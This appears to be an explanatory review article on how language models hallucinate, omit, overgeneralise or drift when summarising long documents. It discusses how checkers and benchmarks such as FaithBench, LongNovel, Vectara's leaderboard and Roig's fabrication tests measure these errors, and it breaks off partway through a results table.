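# Hallucination and topical drift when language models summarise long documents, and whether shorter inputs, structured summaries and supplied prompts reduce them

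## What can go wrong when a model summarises a long text

Summarising a document means producing a shorter version that keeps its important content. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now summarise news stories, patient records, novels and course readings. Their summaries are nearly always fluent, but fluency is a poor guide to accuracy. A model may include a claim that has no basis in the text, leave out the one point a reader needed, offer generalities that would fit any document, or drift to a related subject. Researchers do not all use the same definitions for these failures, so error rates from different studies can be hard to compare.

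### From source to summary, one token at a time

Language models process text as tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words, single characters or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb of about 75 English words per 100 tokens. Each developer splits text differently, so token counts from different studies are only roughly comparable. For example, a set of long samples in *LongNovel* (2026), a collection of Chinese and English fiction for testing hallucination detectors, averages about 100,000 tokens under Qwen-3's splitting rules and about 140,000 under GPT-4o's.

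The context length is the number of tokens a model receives at once, and the context window is the most it can accept. Anthropic's developer guide *Context windows* likens the window to a "working memory", separate from the far larger body of text the company trained the model on. The window has to hold the instructions, the source text, any earlier conversation, and the summary as the model writes it. It also has to hold the reasoning that many current models generate before the answer, much of which the user never sees.

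The model produces the summary one token at a time. At each step it computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the quantity

P(next token | source, instructions, output so far)

where the bar means "given". The software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the output, and runs the calculation again with the output one token longer. Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, illustrate a single step with the sentence "The Bank of Canada is expected to ___ interest rates", where a model might give "raise" a probability of 0.6, "cut" 0.3 and "hold" 0.1. A setting called temperature controls how often the software takes one of the less likely options.

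Suppose a report forecasts a rate cut. With the report in its context window, a capable model will assign most of the probability to "cut". How much depends on how strongly that one line influences the calculation, relative to the rest of the window and the patterns learned in training. No step compares the finished sentence with the source. A reasoning model can draft a summary, criticise it and revise it, which may catch mistakes, but it generates the criticism token by token too. An early mistake also becomes part of the input for later text, so once the model has written "raise", it is likely to add a reason for raising rates.

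### One passage, five faulty sentences

Here is an invented passage from a town council's report:

> In March and April 2019 the town of Tarnbridge closed Mill Street to cars for six weeks. Counters at both ends of the street recorded 14 per cent more pedestrians than in the same weeks of 2018. Of the street's 22 shopkeepers, nine reported higher takings and five reported lower. Ruth Adeyemi, the council's engineer, warned that the spring had been unusually dry and that the trial could not show whether people would walk there in winter. The council chose to repeat the closure in November before deciding whether to make it permanent.

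The summary sentence "The number of people on foot fell by 14 per cent during the closure" contradicts the passage. The passage includes both the figure and the closure, but the model has combined them wrongly. "The trial cost the council £40,000" is an unsupported addition, because the passage doesn't mention cost. Both sentences are hallucinations, meaning statements that the source contradicts or does not support. The £40,000 is also a fabrication, a specific answer about something absent from the source. A user can prompt a fabrication like this by asking what the trial cost.

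It is not always as clear as in these examples whether a statement is unsupported. The figure in "Eight shopkeepers saw no change in takings" comes from correctly subtracting nine and five from 22, but some of the eight may never have replied to the council. Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, argue that such sentences need their own category because two careful judges can interpret them differently and reach opposite verdicts. This makes any measure of faithfulness, the share of statements in a summary that the source supports, somewhat uncertain.

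The passage supports every word of this summary sentence: "Counters recorded 14 per cent more people on foot during the closure, and nine shopkeepers reported higher takings." But a reader would still conclude that the trial had gone well, because the sentence leaves out the five shopkeepers with lower takings and Adeyemi's warning. This is an omission, which means that important source content is missing from the summary. Every summary leaves out most of its source, so whether a gap counts as an omission depends on how important the missing content is, and a shopkeeper and a student of research methods would judge that differently.

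"Closing streets to cars brings in more people on foot and helps local shops" is an overgeneralisation. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, define this error as a generalisation broader than the one in the original text, and look for three forms of it. A generic claim leaves out the quantity and covers a whole category, here streets in general where the passage describes one street. A present-tense claim presents what happened in a particular sample as what happens in general. An action-guiding claim turns a finding into advice, such as "Towns should close their shopping streets to cars". The Mill Street sentence is both generic and in the present tense. It might be true, but Peters and Chin-Yee judge a summary only against the original text, reasoning that someone who asks for a summary of a text has asked for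 what is in it.

The last of the five is off the topic: "Many European cities have tried car-free centres, and planners still argue about the effect on trade." One such sentence is a digression, whereas in topical drift the output moves away from the source or the question as the text goes on. *Know When To Stop* (2024) describes a related pattern, semantic drift, in which a text begins with correct facts and later switches to incorrect ones. A summary has to stay with its source, so a drifting passage may be true and still be a failure. Drift can reinforce itself, since a sentence about European cities becomes part of the input from which the model computes the next one.

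### Why a vague sentence can pass a check

"The trial had mixed results and raised questions for the future" is harder to fault than any of the five examples above, because it doesn't contradict the passage. But it would also fit a trial in which half the walkers dropped out, or a trial of a new bus lane. Koupaee and colleagues count a sentence as vague when it specifies so much less than the source that many different realities would be compatible with it. In extreme cases, a checker cannot tell what the sentence claims, so cannot mark it right or wrong. *Prompted Opinion Summarization with GPT-3.5*, a 2022 paper on summaries of customer reviews, gives the example "the service was helpful", which is likely to be faithful to almost any set of favourable reviews but tells a prospective customer very little.

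Vague output is either too general to check, such as "mixed results", which conveys almost no information, or broader than the source supports. Overgeneralisation falls into the second category and is the opposite error, because the summary claims too much.

The loophole exists because hallucination checks measure the share of an output's claims that the source supports. As Santillana (2026) points out in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, a model that states one safe fact and stops therefore gets a perfect score. Santillana proposes also measuring coverage, the share of the relevant facts that the output conveys. This requires a complete list of relevant facts, so Santillana used Formula 1 timing data, from which software can derive one. Anyone could write such a list for the Mill Street passage in a few minutes, but for a novel, people would first have to agree on which facts matter.

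Studies also define "hallucination" differently. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), which deals with summaries of financial texts, lists ten types, including over-generalisation and the omission of qualifiers that made a claim tentative. *LongNovel* lists eight, covering errors such as wrong names, wrong numbers, reversed logic and invented events, but has no separate type for claims that are too broad. Its labelling procedure is also designed to avoid marking over-simplified summaries as hallucinated. The sentence about closing streets would be an error under the first scheme but might well pass under the second.

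### From a page or two to whole books

The first neural summarisers could take in only a page or two. Researchers built several of them on BERT, a model Google released in 2018 that accepted 512 tokens, or fewer than 400 English words. BART, which Facebook released the following year, accepted 1,024. Longer documents were usually cut off at the limit, so the model summarised only the text before that point.

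News articles suited summarisation systems because they were short. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, examined one-sentence summaries of BBC stories and introduced a distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations that later work has largely kept. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the source, while an extrinsic one adds material that the source does not contain. One of the articles reports that Zac Goldsmith has won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London, with Labour's Sadiq Khan as his likely rival. One system produced "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", an intrinsic error because the article mentions both Khan and the office but does not say he had held it. Another produced "Nigel Goldsmith", an extrinsic error because the article does not mention a Nigel.

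Later authors often take "intrinsic" to mean "contradicting the source". *Challenges in Domain-Specific Abstractive Summarization and How to Overcome them* (2023), for example, uses the case of a summary that dates a 2020 earthquake to 2015. The original definition is a little wider, because it includes the statement that Khan had been mayor, which the BBC article neither supports nor contradicts.

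Maynez and colleagues also separated faithfulness from factual truth. One system correctly added that the mayoral election was in 2016, a fact that appeared nowhere in the article. Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept such additions where they improve a summary, and noted that the field had no consensus on this. Koupaee and colleagues take the stricter view that a summary is faithful only if its content follows from the document. A practical argument for the stricter view with long documents is that a reader who has not read the source cannot tell a true addition from a false one, and will attribute both to the source's author.

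Input limits then rose very quickly. In May 2023, SiliconANGLE (2023) put ChatGPT's context window at about 4,000 tokens and GPT-4's at 32,768. That month Anthropic raised Claude's from 9,000 to 100,000. The company's announcement, *Introducing 100K Context Windows* (2023), describes how staff loaded the whole of *The Great Gatsby*, 72,000 tokens, with one line changed to make Nick Carraway a software engineer, and asked the model to find the change. Whole books now fitted into a single input, but finding one changed line is a different task from summarising, which draws on information throughout the text. In *Introducing Claude 2.1*, Willison recorded further increases, to 128,000 tokens for GPT-4 Turbo and 200,000 for Claude. Google followed in February 2024 with Gemini 1.5, whose window Gartenberg (2024), in *What is a long context window?*, described as the longest of any large model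 to that date.

Context windows of a million tokens are now common. Anthropic lists that size for all its recent Claude models, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a limit of 922,000 input tokens, nearly 700,000 English words and more than *War and Peace*. Some research still uses "long" for much shorter texts. In *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024) generally count a task as long-form once the documents reach 2,000 tokens, about 1,500 words.

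### How much text, and in what form

Suppose the Mill Street passage is on page 212 of a 400-page council report, and a student wants to know what the trial showed. If a model receives only the first 50 pages, any specific result it generates will be a fabrication or, at best, a lucky guess. The full report contains the evidence, but in about a hundred words out of perhaps 150,000, and only testing can show whether so small a part of the input still determines what the model writes about the result. Anthropic warns developers that accuracy and recall decline as the token count grows, and controlled experiments on input length have tried to measure by how much.

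A middle option is to give the model a summary of each chapter instead of the chapters themselves. The input is then short and still covers the whole report. OpenAI suggests summarising or dividing text that is too large for the context window, but making the text fit does not necessarily make the final summary more accurate. If the chapter summary contains only "a trial closure increased the number of people on foot", Adeyemi's warning is missing from the model's input. The final summary could then be faithful to that input but misleading about the report.

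The other way is to change the instructions and leave the source alone. If the prompt is "Summarise this report", the model chooses what to cover. A teacher who knows the reading can make most of that choice in advance by giving the class a more specific prompt, known as an instructor-supplied prompt, such as "Explain what the Mill Street trial could and could not show, and why the council's engineer was cautious". But if the model receives only the first 50 pages, which don't mention the engineer's caution, it has to invent that caution to follow the prompt.

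## How errors are counted, and the rates that readers and benchmarks report

A person can count the errors in a summary by reading the source and marking each statement as supported or unsupported. This is the most trustworthy method, but a novel takes many hours to read, so most published error rates come from a second program that compares the summary with the source. These checking programs also make many mistakes, and how many depends partly on the length of the text. An error rate that rises with length may therefore reflect worse summaries or less accurate checking.

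### What human readers found

Kim, Chang and colleagues made the first large human count of errors in summaries of whole books in *FABLES* (2024). They chose 26 works of fiction published in 2023 and 2024, which were unlikely to be in the models' training data, and hired people who had already read them. The readers judged 3,158 claims from summaries by five models, at a cost of about $5,200. They found about 90 per cent of the claims by Claude 3 Opus faithful, 78 per cent of those by GPT-4, and 70 per cent of those by Mixtral, which anyone could download. Most of the false claims were about events or the state of a character, and readers usually had to reason indirectly from the story to detect them.

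All five models are long out of date. The rates also reveal little about the effect of length because, as *LongNovel* points out, the books in FABLES are nearly all of a similar size. The models summarised each book in parts and then merged the summaries, so some of the errors may come from the merging.

Even careful readers disagree about what to count. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025) had 11 people, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, label 750 summaries that ten models wrote of short passages. When the annotators worked alone, their agreement was sometimes no better than chance. After they discussed their differences, it reached 0.75 for the clear cases, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They labelled an unsupported addition "benign" if common sense or general knowledge backed it up, "questionable" if people might reasonably disagree about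 it, and "unwanted" if it was plainly a hallucination without such backing.

The results depend greatly on which labels are counted. Among Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries, 48 per cent contained an unwanted hallucination, 61 per cent an unwanted or questionable one, and 83 per cent a hallucination of any sort. The model tied for third best of the ten on the narrowest count but came seventh on the broadest. These percentages are much higher than ordinary use would produce, because Bao and colleagues chose passages whose summaries the automatic checkers had disagreed about.

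### How a program scores a summary

Most checking programs follow roughly the same steps. The program first splits the summary into atomic claims, the smallest statements that someone could judge true or false against the source. For example, "Tarnbridge closed Mill Street for six weeks and counted 14 per cent more pedestrians" contains two atomic claims. The program also divides the source into passages, such as chapters, sections or fixed-length blocks.

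A language model then estimates, for each pairing of a passage with a claim, whether the passage entails the claim, meaning that anyone who accepts the passage must accept the claim too. The estimate is a number between 0 and 1. For each claim the program keeps only the highest number, since a claim about page 212 needs no support from page 30. The score for the summary is the average of these highest numbers:

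F = (1/m) × Σⱼ maxᵢ e(dᵢ, cⱼ)

Here c₁ to cₘ are the claims, d₁ to dₙ are the passages, and e(dᵢ, cⱼ) is the estimate that passage i entails claim j.

To see this at work, take the invented Tarnbridge report again and suppose that page 30 names Ruth Adeyemi as the person who designed the Mill Street trial. Page 212 contains the passage about the trial, including Adeyemi's warning, and page 305 deals with the cost of road repairs. A model produces a summary with four claims, and a checker gives them these scores, which are also invented:

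| Claim | Page 30 | Page 212 | Page 305 | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The town closed Mill Street to cars for six weeks | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Counters recorded 14 per cent more pedestrians | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| The trial's designer warned that it could not show whether people would walk there in winter | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| The trial cost £40,000 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

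The average of the last column is 2.40 ÷ 4, or 0.60. But three of the four claims are true to the report, so the correct figure is 0.75. The checker scored the third claim too low because the evidence for it is split across two pages. Page 30 shows that Adeyemi designed the trial and page 212 contains the warning. Neither contains both facts, so neither entails the claim alone, and the formula never combines them. If the checker received both pages as one passage and gave the claim 0.95, the summary's score would rise to about 0.74.

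Long documents make this problem worse, because a good summary of one combines material from distant parts of it. A summary that copied one sentence from each chapter would score better on this formula than one that connected the chapters.

Taking the highest number can also cause the opposite error, accepting a false claim. Suppose a checker finds support for a false claim in one of every hundred unrelated passages. If those mistakes were independent, the chance of at least one in a source of 100 passages would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Real mistakes are not independent, so the true figure could be quite different, but a longer source still gives a false claim more chances to pass.

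Some programs check whole sentences instead of atomic claims, which saves a step but gives a single verdict to a sentence that may be only half right. Others search the source for the few sentences most similar to the claim and test the claim against only those. A checker with a large enough context window can read the entire source without dividing it into passages, so in principle it can verify a claim whose evidence is split across two pages.

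### How often the checkers are right

Wan and colleagues tested these options on eight datasets, totalling just over 1,000 examples, in which people had already judged summaries for faithfulness. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity (the share of faulty summaries that the checker flags) and specificity (the share of sound ones that it passes). A checker that passes everything has a specificity of 100 per cent and a sensitivity of zero, so its balanced accuracy is 50 per cent, the same as random guessing.

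GPT-4o with the whole source in its input had the highest average, at only 64.1 per cent. It reached 80.1 per cent on summaries of medical papers but only 52.2 per cent on sets of news stories. MiniCheck, a much smaller model built for this purpose, averaged 63.3 per cent when it scored each document separately and kept the highest score, and GPT-4o had the same average with that method. GPT-4o's average fell to 59.9 per cent with the mean score across documents and to 57.8 per cent with the lowest, as one would expect when most documents are unrelated to a given sentence.

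The order of the documents also affected the checker's accuracy, although it should make no difference to whether a summary is accurate. Wan and colleagues took five of the datasets and moved the documents most relevant to each summary to the beginning, middle or end of the input. With GPT-4o as the checker, balanced accuracy changed by up to 7.8 percentage points. Every rearrangement they tried raised accuracy on the news stories and the medical papers and lowered it on the other three datasets. They recommend scoring each document separately, which makes the order irrelevant and lowers accuracy by less than a point on average.

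The 64 per cent is a poor guide to how well the best checker would do today, because GPT-4o is now an old model and better checkers exist. The sources were also short by current standards, averaging between 767 and 7,644 words depending on the dataset, and many of the summaries came from systems such as BART, whose mistakes may differ from those of a current model. However, many of the published rates for long documents were produced with checkers of about this generation.

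A checker this inaccurate badly distorts an error rate. Suppose its sensitivity and specificity are both 64 per cent, and 50 of 1,000 claims are wrong. It will flag 32 of the 50 wrong claims and 36 per cent of the 950 correct ones, or 342, for a total of 374. Someone who took the output at face value would report an error rate of 37 per cent, when the true rate is 5 per cent. Fewer than one in eleven of the flagged claims would be wrong.

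For a true error rate p, the share of claims that this checker flags is

0.64p + 0.36(1 − p) = 0.36 + 0.28p

If the true error rate doubles from 5 to 10 per cent, the flagged share rises only from 37.4 to 38.8 per cent. But if the error rate stays at 5 per cent and the checker's specificity falls from 64 to 62 per cent, because the text is longer or harder, the flagged share rises to 39.3 per cent, which looks as if the model's error rate had more than doubled.

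A checker with the same balanced accuracy can also understate the error rate, because many pairs of sensitivity and specificity average 64 per cent. One that catches 30 per cent of wrong claims and passes 98 per cent of correct ones would flag 3.4 per cent of the same 1,000 claims, fewer than are actually wrong. If researchers knew the checker's sensitivity and specificity on the texts in question, they could use the equation to correct the rate. They would need people to check a sample of the same summaries to measure both, because a balanced accuracy measured on news stories is not a substitute.

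FaithBench suggests that on difficult cases, missed errors are the main problem. The best checker that Bao and colleagues tested against their human labels reached a balanced accuracy of 62.3 per cent, and GPT-4o with a simple prompt reached 56.2 per cent. For most of the checkers, over 70 per cent of the mistakes were summaries that contained an unwanted hallucination but were judged consistent with the source. It helped to split the summary into sentences or claims before checking. RAGAS and TruLens, the two tools that did this, scored 5 to 10 percentage points higher with GPT-4o than GPT-4o did when it judged the summary whole. Most of the passages were between 106 and 380 words long, so long sources cannot explain these results. Subtle errors are hard to catch even in a few paragraphs, and in a longer document the checker must also find the relevant evidence.

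### The same summary in different words

A dependable checker should give two summaries the same score if they mean the same thing. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, used this idea to test six checkers without anyone having to read the sources. They took summaries of science fiction stories, of judgments by the European Court of Human Rights, and of groups of computer science papers, and had GPT-4o rewrite each one in seven ways. It paraphrased them, simplified them, swapped in synonyms, narrowed the vocabulary, compressed them, inserted an unrelated sentence from the source, and rephrased statements as logically equivalent negatives. For example, "the council repeated the closure before deciding" might become "the council did not decide until it had repeated the closure".

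All six checkers' scores changed, but by very different amounts. MiniCheck was among the steadiest, though it still had trouble with the negatives, especially in the legal summaries. UniEval, which scores a text through a set of questions about it, had trouble with negatives in all three subjects. AlignScore, which was trained on several kinds of text comparison, had its scores drop sharply when GPT-4o paraphrased or compressed the legal summaries.

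The amount of evidence around a sentence also affected the scores. Mujahid and colleagues used a program to find the source sentences most similar to each summary sentence. They then scored the summary sentence against those source sentences alone, with one neighbour on each side, and with two. AlignScore's average for the unedited legal summaries rose from 0.36 to 0.52 to 0.64. A researcher who reported these averages as faithfulness could have called the same summaries about one-third or nearly two-thirds faithful, depending on a setting few readers would ask about. The averages varied even more between checkers. With two neighbours on each side, UniEval's average for the legal summaries was 0.84 and BARTScore's was 0.16.

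The wider window probably helped because legal arguments run over several sentences, much as the claim about Adeyemi ran over two pages. But two neighbours do not help when the other half of the evidence is 180 pages away. In the legal judgments and the stories, the checkers also tended to give lower scores to sentences that resembled many parts of the source. Such sentences are often general statements that compress a long stretch of text. The pattern reversed in the computer science papers, possibly because several papers repeated the same point and any of them could support it.

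Without human judgements, these tests can show only that a checker is inconsistent. They cannot show which of two scores is more accurate, or whether the general statements scored low because the checker failed or because more of them were wrong. GPT-4o may also have changed the meaning of some summaries when it rewrote them. Mujahid and colleagues screened for this with another program, but acknowledge that they cannot be sure every edit preserved the meaning. Many edits would have to be faulty to explain all the swings in score, though, and the window test involved no editing.

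### Checkers on long novels

The datasets discussed so far use texts of at most a few thousand words. *LongNovel* tests checkers on stretches of fiction of about 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 100,000 tokens. A checker receives the text and a summary and scores the summary's consistency out of 5, where 2 or less means that it contains hallucinations. Half of the 600 test summaries contain hallucinations. Some of the errors arose when models summarised the text, and others were planted by instructing a model to alter a human-written summary in a particular way, such as reversing a cause and its effect.

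The results for three commercial models do not show a common effect of length:

| Balanced accuracy (%) | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.5 | 66.5 | 68.0 | 67.0 |
| GPT-5.2-chat | 78.5 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 74.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 78.5 | 81.0 | 83.0 | 83.0 |

Claude's accuracy fell by 8.5 points between the shortest and longest texts, while DeepSeek's rose. GPT's dipped, rose and then fell to its lowest point. Each of the two longest settings had only 100 summaries, so chance could account for much of this. The 95 per cent interval for Claude at 100,000 tokens runs from 58 to 76 per cent, which includes its score at 16,000. Claude's accuracy fell by 3 points instead of 8.5 when the prompt told it to work through the comparison step by step. The same instruction made an older DeepSeek model, V3, less accurate at every length.

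Smaller models did fail clearly on the longer texts. MiniCheck was at chance at 16,000 tokens and scored 31 per cent at 100,000. Scores can fall below chance because *LongNovel* counts a missing verdict as wrong. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, scored zero on the two longest sets because it repeated itself or wrote a new summary instead of judging the one it had. Training can prevent some of this. Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size, went from 48 to 76 per cent at 100,000 tokens after the researchers trained it on thousands of labelled examples, none longer than about 36,000 tokens. Liu, Halder and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Long Context Hallucination Detection*, also found that a small specialised model could beat general ones. Their model divides a long input into pieces and combines what it finds in them.

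Dividing the text was less reliable in *LongNovel*. The researchers matched short segments of each summary to parts of the novel and passed a summary only if every segment passed. At 64,000 tokens, GPT-5.2-chat improved slightly, from 81 to 83 per cent, but DeepSeek-V3 dropped from 68 to 51 per cent. Requiring every segment to pass is much stricter than averaging. If a checker correctly passes 97 per cent of error-free segments, and its mistakes are independent, an error-free summary of 20 segments will pass only 54 per cent of the time.

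Some of the checkers' mistakes in *LongNovel* would be easy for a person to avoid. Checkers flagged a summary for using different words from the novel or for leaving out a minor detail. Sometimes a checker reported a hallucination and then offered a correction identical to the sentence it had criticised. In other cases it could not connect a series of actions and conversations in the story with the summary's correct description of what they amounted to. This is the same difficulty that checkers have with general statements, but with far more text to connect.

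As the source texts got longer between settings, the reference summaries did too, from about 900 words for the shortest texts to 1,500 for the longest. The checkers therefore had more statements to verify as well as more source text to verify them against.

### Longer summaries have more to get wrong

The length of a summary affects error counts even with a perfect checker. If each claim has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a summary with ten claims has an 18 per cent chance of containing at least one error, and one with 30 claims has a 45 per cent chance. If one model writes ten claims per summary and another writes 30, a study that counts summaries with errors will report a much higher rate for the second model, while a study that counts claims will find the two equally accurate. Long documents usually get longer summaries, so counting whole summaries can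 make errors appear to increase with source length even when the error rate per claim stays the same.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that output length can also make detection methods look better than they are. In its experiments, two small open models gave short answers to factual questions. Simple measures, such as the average length of a model's answers and how much that length varied when it answered repeatedly, often predicted errors as well as sophisticated detectors such as semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how far they differ in meaning.

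Part of the trouble came from how researchers decided which answers were wrong. Many had used ROUGE, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer, and counted low overlap as hallucination. But ROUGE is sensitive to length, so repeating an answer changes its score without changing the facts. When *The Illusion of Progress* used GPT-4o mini to judge the answers instead, the score of a detector based on the probabilities the answering model assigned to its own words fell from 0.85 to 0.58 in one test, where 0.5 is chance. On 200 answers that people had also judged, GPT-4o mini's verdicts agreed with theirs far better than ROUGE did, at 0.72 against 0.14, where 0 is chance.

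The result is a good reason to compare any hallucination detector with a plain word count, although summaries differ from short answers and a long summary is not wrong merely because it is long. If the word count does as well, the detector's scores may depend little on whether the source supports the text.

### Vectara's leaderboard before and after 2025

The best-known published rates for summarisation come from Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting and correcting hallucinations. For its leaderboard, Vectara asks each model to summarise a collection of articles using only their contents. Its own checker, HHEM, then gives each summary a single score between 0 and 1. A score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination, and the published rate is the share of summaries that fall below that threshold. Refusals do not count as failures, so a model could lower its rate by declining hard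 articles, but Vectara reports refusals separately, which makes this visible.

By 2025 many of the top models had similar rates, and in November of that year Vectara introduced a new version with longer and harder articles. Rates on this version were much higher. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest at 3.3 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released as its most capable model, had a rate of 13.6 per cent. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10 per cent. These figures are a year old and the developers have since released stronger models, so the figures don't show which current model hallucinates least.

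It would be easy to conclude that longer articles caused the rise. But the company changed several other things at the same time:

| | Old leaderboard | New leaderboard, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of articles | 1,000 | Over 7,700 |
| Length | Mostly 106 to 380 words in the passages used for FaithBench | Up to 32,000 tokens |
| Content | Passages from existing research datasets, some written to trick models | Ten subjects including law and medicine, about half of the articles highly complex |
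| Instruction | Earlier wording | New wording, with a ban on inference and a limit on summary length |
| Checker | HHEM-2.1 in August 2025 | HHEM-2.3 |

The checker versions come from an archived copy of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* and from DEV.co's *hallucination-leaderboard*, a software firm's profile of the project that gives May 2026 as the date of the project's last update. A stricter checker would raise every model's rate even if the summaries had stayed the same, and harder material would raise the rates too. One of the new articles, on how the voltages on a chip's pins determine the way it starts up, is difficult to summarise at any length.

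The new leaderboard allows a better comparison among its own articles, because the instruction and the checker were the same throughout. Vectara sorted these articles into ten groups by length and found that the rate generally rose with length. Complexity might explain the trend, since technical manuals and legal documents tend to be long, and the company's separate comparison found consistently higher rates for complex articles. Summary length might also explain it. The instruction allows a summary up to a fifth as long as the article, which is 100 words for a 500-word news story and 4,000 for a 20,000-word report. Because HHEM gives one verdict per summary, the longer one has many more chances to fail.

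The reliability of that verdict is also uncertain. On the difficult cases in FaithBench, HHEM-2.1 had a balanced accuracy of 55.3 per cent. The later version may be better, but the articles are private, which stops developers from training models on them and prevents outsiders from checking the results. Vectara has a commercial reason to present hallucination as a serious and continuing problem, and its announcement of the new leaderboard ends by recommending its own products. However, Vectara staff led the FaithBench study and published their own checker's poor result.

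To measure the effect of document length alone, researchers would need to vary only the amount of text around the relevant facts, and keep the facts, the instruction, the summary size and the checker the same. They would also need people to read a sample at each document length to confirm that the checker was equally accurate at every length.

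## Experiments that change how much text the model receives

Vectara compared short articles with long ones, but the long ones also tended to be harder and to get longer summaries. Other researchers have controlled the amount of text directly. Some add documents to the input and repeat the task. Others keep the task and the relevant facts the same and add only padding, which is text unrelated to the question. Adding documents is closer to what people do with real reports, but padding better isolates the effect of length.

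### Asking about things that are not there

Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, put 172 billion tokens through 35 models to measure how often they invent answers about the documents in their input. Roig filled a database with invented entities and details, then used templates to turn it into readable documents, so no language model wrote any of the text. Most tests of this kind instead start with real documents and pay people to find the facts in them. Because Roig's database lists everything that exists in the invented world, a program can mark the answers by fixed rules, without the unreliable checkers that most summarisation studies depend on.

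There are twelve types of question. Four ask for a fact from a single document, and six require the model to combine several documents, for example by counting or comparing. The last two are trap questions, which the documents can't answer. One type asks about something that appears nowhere in the documents, and the other asks for a detail that a particular document leaves out. With the Tarnbridge report, "How long did the council close Bridge Street?" would be a trap question if the report never mentioned a Bridge Street, and "What did the Mill Street trial cost?" would be one if the report left out the cost. Roig's fabrication rate is the share of trap questions that a model gets wrong.

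All 35 models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Roig tested all of them with inputs of 32,000 tokens, 26 with 128,000, and 11 with 200,000, because many models do not support the longer inputs. Each model answered the questions eight times at each of four temperatures. Each rate below is the lowest that the model reached at any temperature on any hardware. A dash means Roig did not test the model at that length.

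| Best-case fabrication rate (%) | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 | 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.19 | 3.19 | – |
| MiniMax M2 | 6.55 | 7.22 | – |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.04 | 13.75 | 69.53 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.04 | 7.99 | 10.25 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 12.20 | 16.88 | 27.52 |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.27 | 10.42 | 46.73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.98 | 32.15 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.67 | 53.89 | – |

GLM 4.6 and Qwen3 Next invented answers to the trap questions at the same rate at 32,000 tokens, so a test at that length would not have revealed the difference between them at 200,000. At the longer length, GLM 4.6 invented answers to about seven in ten of the questions and Qwen3 Next to about one in ten.

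Roig writes in the abstract that fabrication rises steeply with length, "nearly tripling at 128K and exceeding 10% for all models at 200K". The near-tripling occurred in one model, GLM 4.5, which had the lowest rate and rose by two percentage points. Seven of the 26 models fabricated less at 128,000 tokens than at 32,000. Roig discusses three of these and notes that they were poor models whose ability to find real facts got worse. But another of the seven, GLM 4.7, had the seventh-highest overall accuracy at 128,000 tokens. Across all 26 models, the median change was a rise of 3.8 percentage points.

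The results at 200,000 tokens are more consistent. All 11 models tested fabricated more than they did at 32,000, five of them by more than ten percentage points. However, of the five models that had stayed below 10 per cent at 128,000 tokens, Roig could test only Qwen3 Next at 200,000. The claim that every model exceeds 10 per cent at 200,000 therefore does not cover four of the best models.

Some of the smaller changes may be noise. Qwen3 235B had fabrication rates of 24.0 and 21.6 per cent on two servers with the same hardware, at the same length and temperature. DeepSeek V3.1 had a rate of 14.4 per cent on one type of hardware and 6.4 per cent on another, and Roig suspects the two used different versions of the software that runs the models. Roig's earlier study with the same method, *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026), is harder to reconcile with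 the later figures. In it, Qwen3 Next's fabrication rate fell from 40.9 per cent at 32,000 tokens to 9.6 at 128,000, then rose to 15.2 at 200,000. The later study used many more questions at each length, which is a reason to trust it more. The steep rise for GLM 4.6 appeared in both studies.

Longer inputs also made some models repeat themselves until they reached the output limit. This almost never happened at 32,000 tokens, except with a few small models, but at 128,000 tokens and a temperature of zero, Llama 3.1 8B did it in 14 per cent of its answers. Scores also fell more on questions that required several documents than on questions about one. As the input grew from 32,000 to 200,000 tokens, Qwen3 Coder 480B's score fell from 93 to 82 per cent on single-document questions and from 93 to 61 per cent on multi-document questions. Summarising a long report also requires combining material,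 so the drop on multi-document questions is probably more relevant here.

The trap questions have no close equivalent in ordinary summarising. A model asked "What did the trial cost?" must either refuse or invent a figure, but a model asked only for a summary can leave cost out. Roig acknowledges that the rates may differ for summarisation and for commercial models. Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, a vendor to companies that use models for document work, though the paper's findings are not favourable to the technology.

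*Not All Needles Are Found* (Ebrahimzadeh and Salili, 2026) tested four commercial models. The researchers planted invented facts in condensed versions of Balzac's *La Comédie humaine* and asked 30 questions each time. The inputs ranged from 10% to 100% of each model's limit. On their faithfulness score, 100 means no fabrication.

| | Limit (tokens) | Facts found, all lengths (%) | Facts found, at the limit (%) | Faithfulness, all lengths (%) | Faithfulness, at the limit (%) |
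|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,000,000 | 98.4 | 99.0 | 86.5 | 86.0 |
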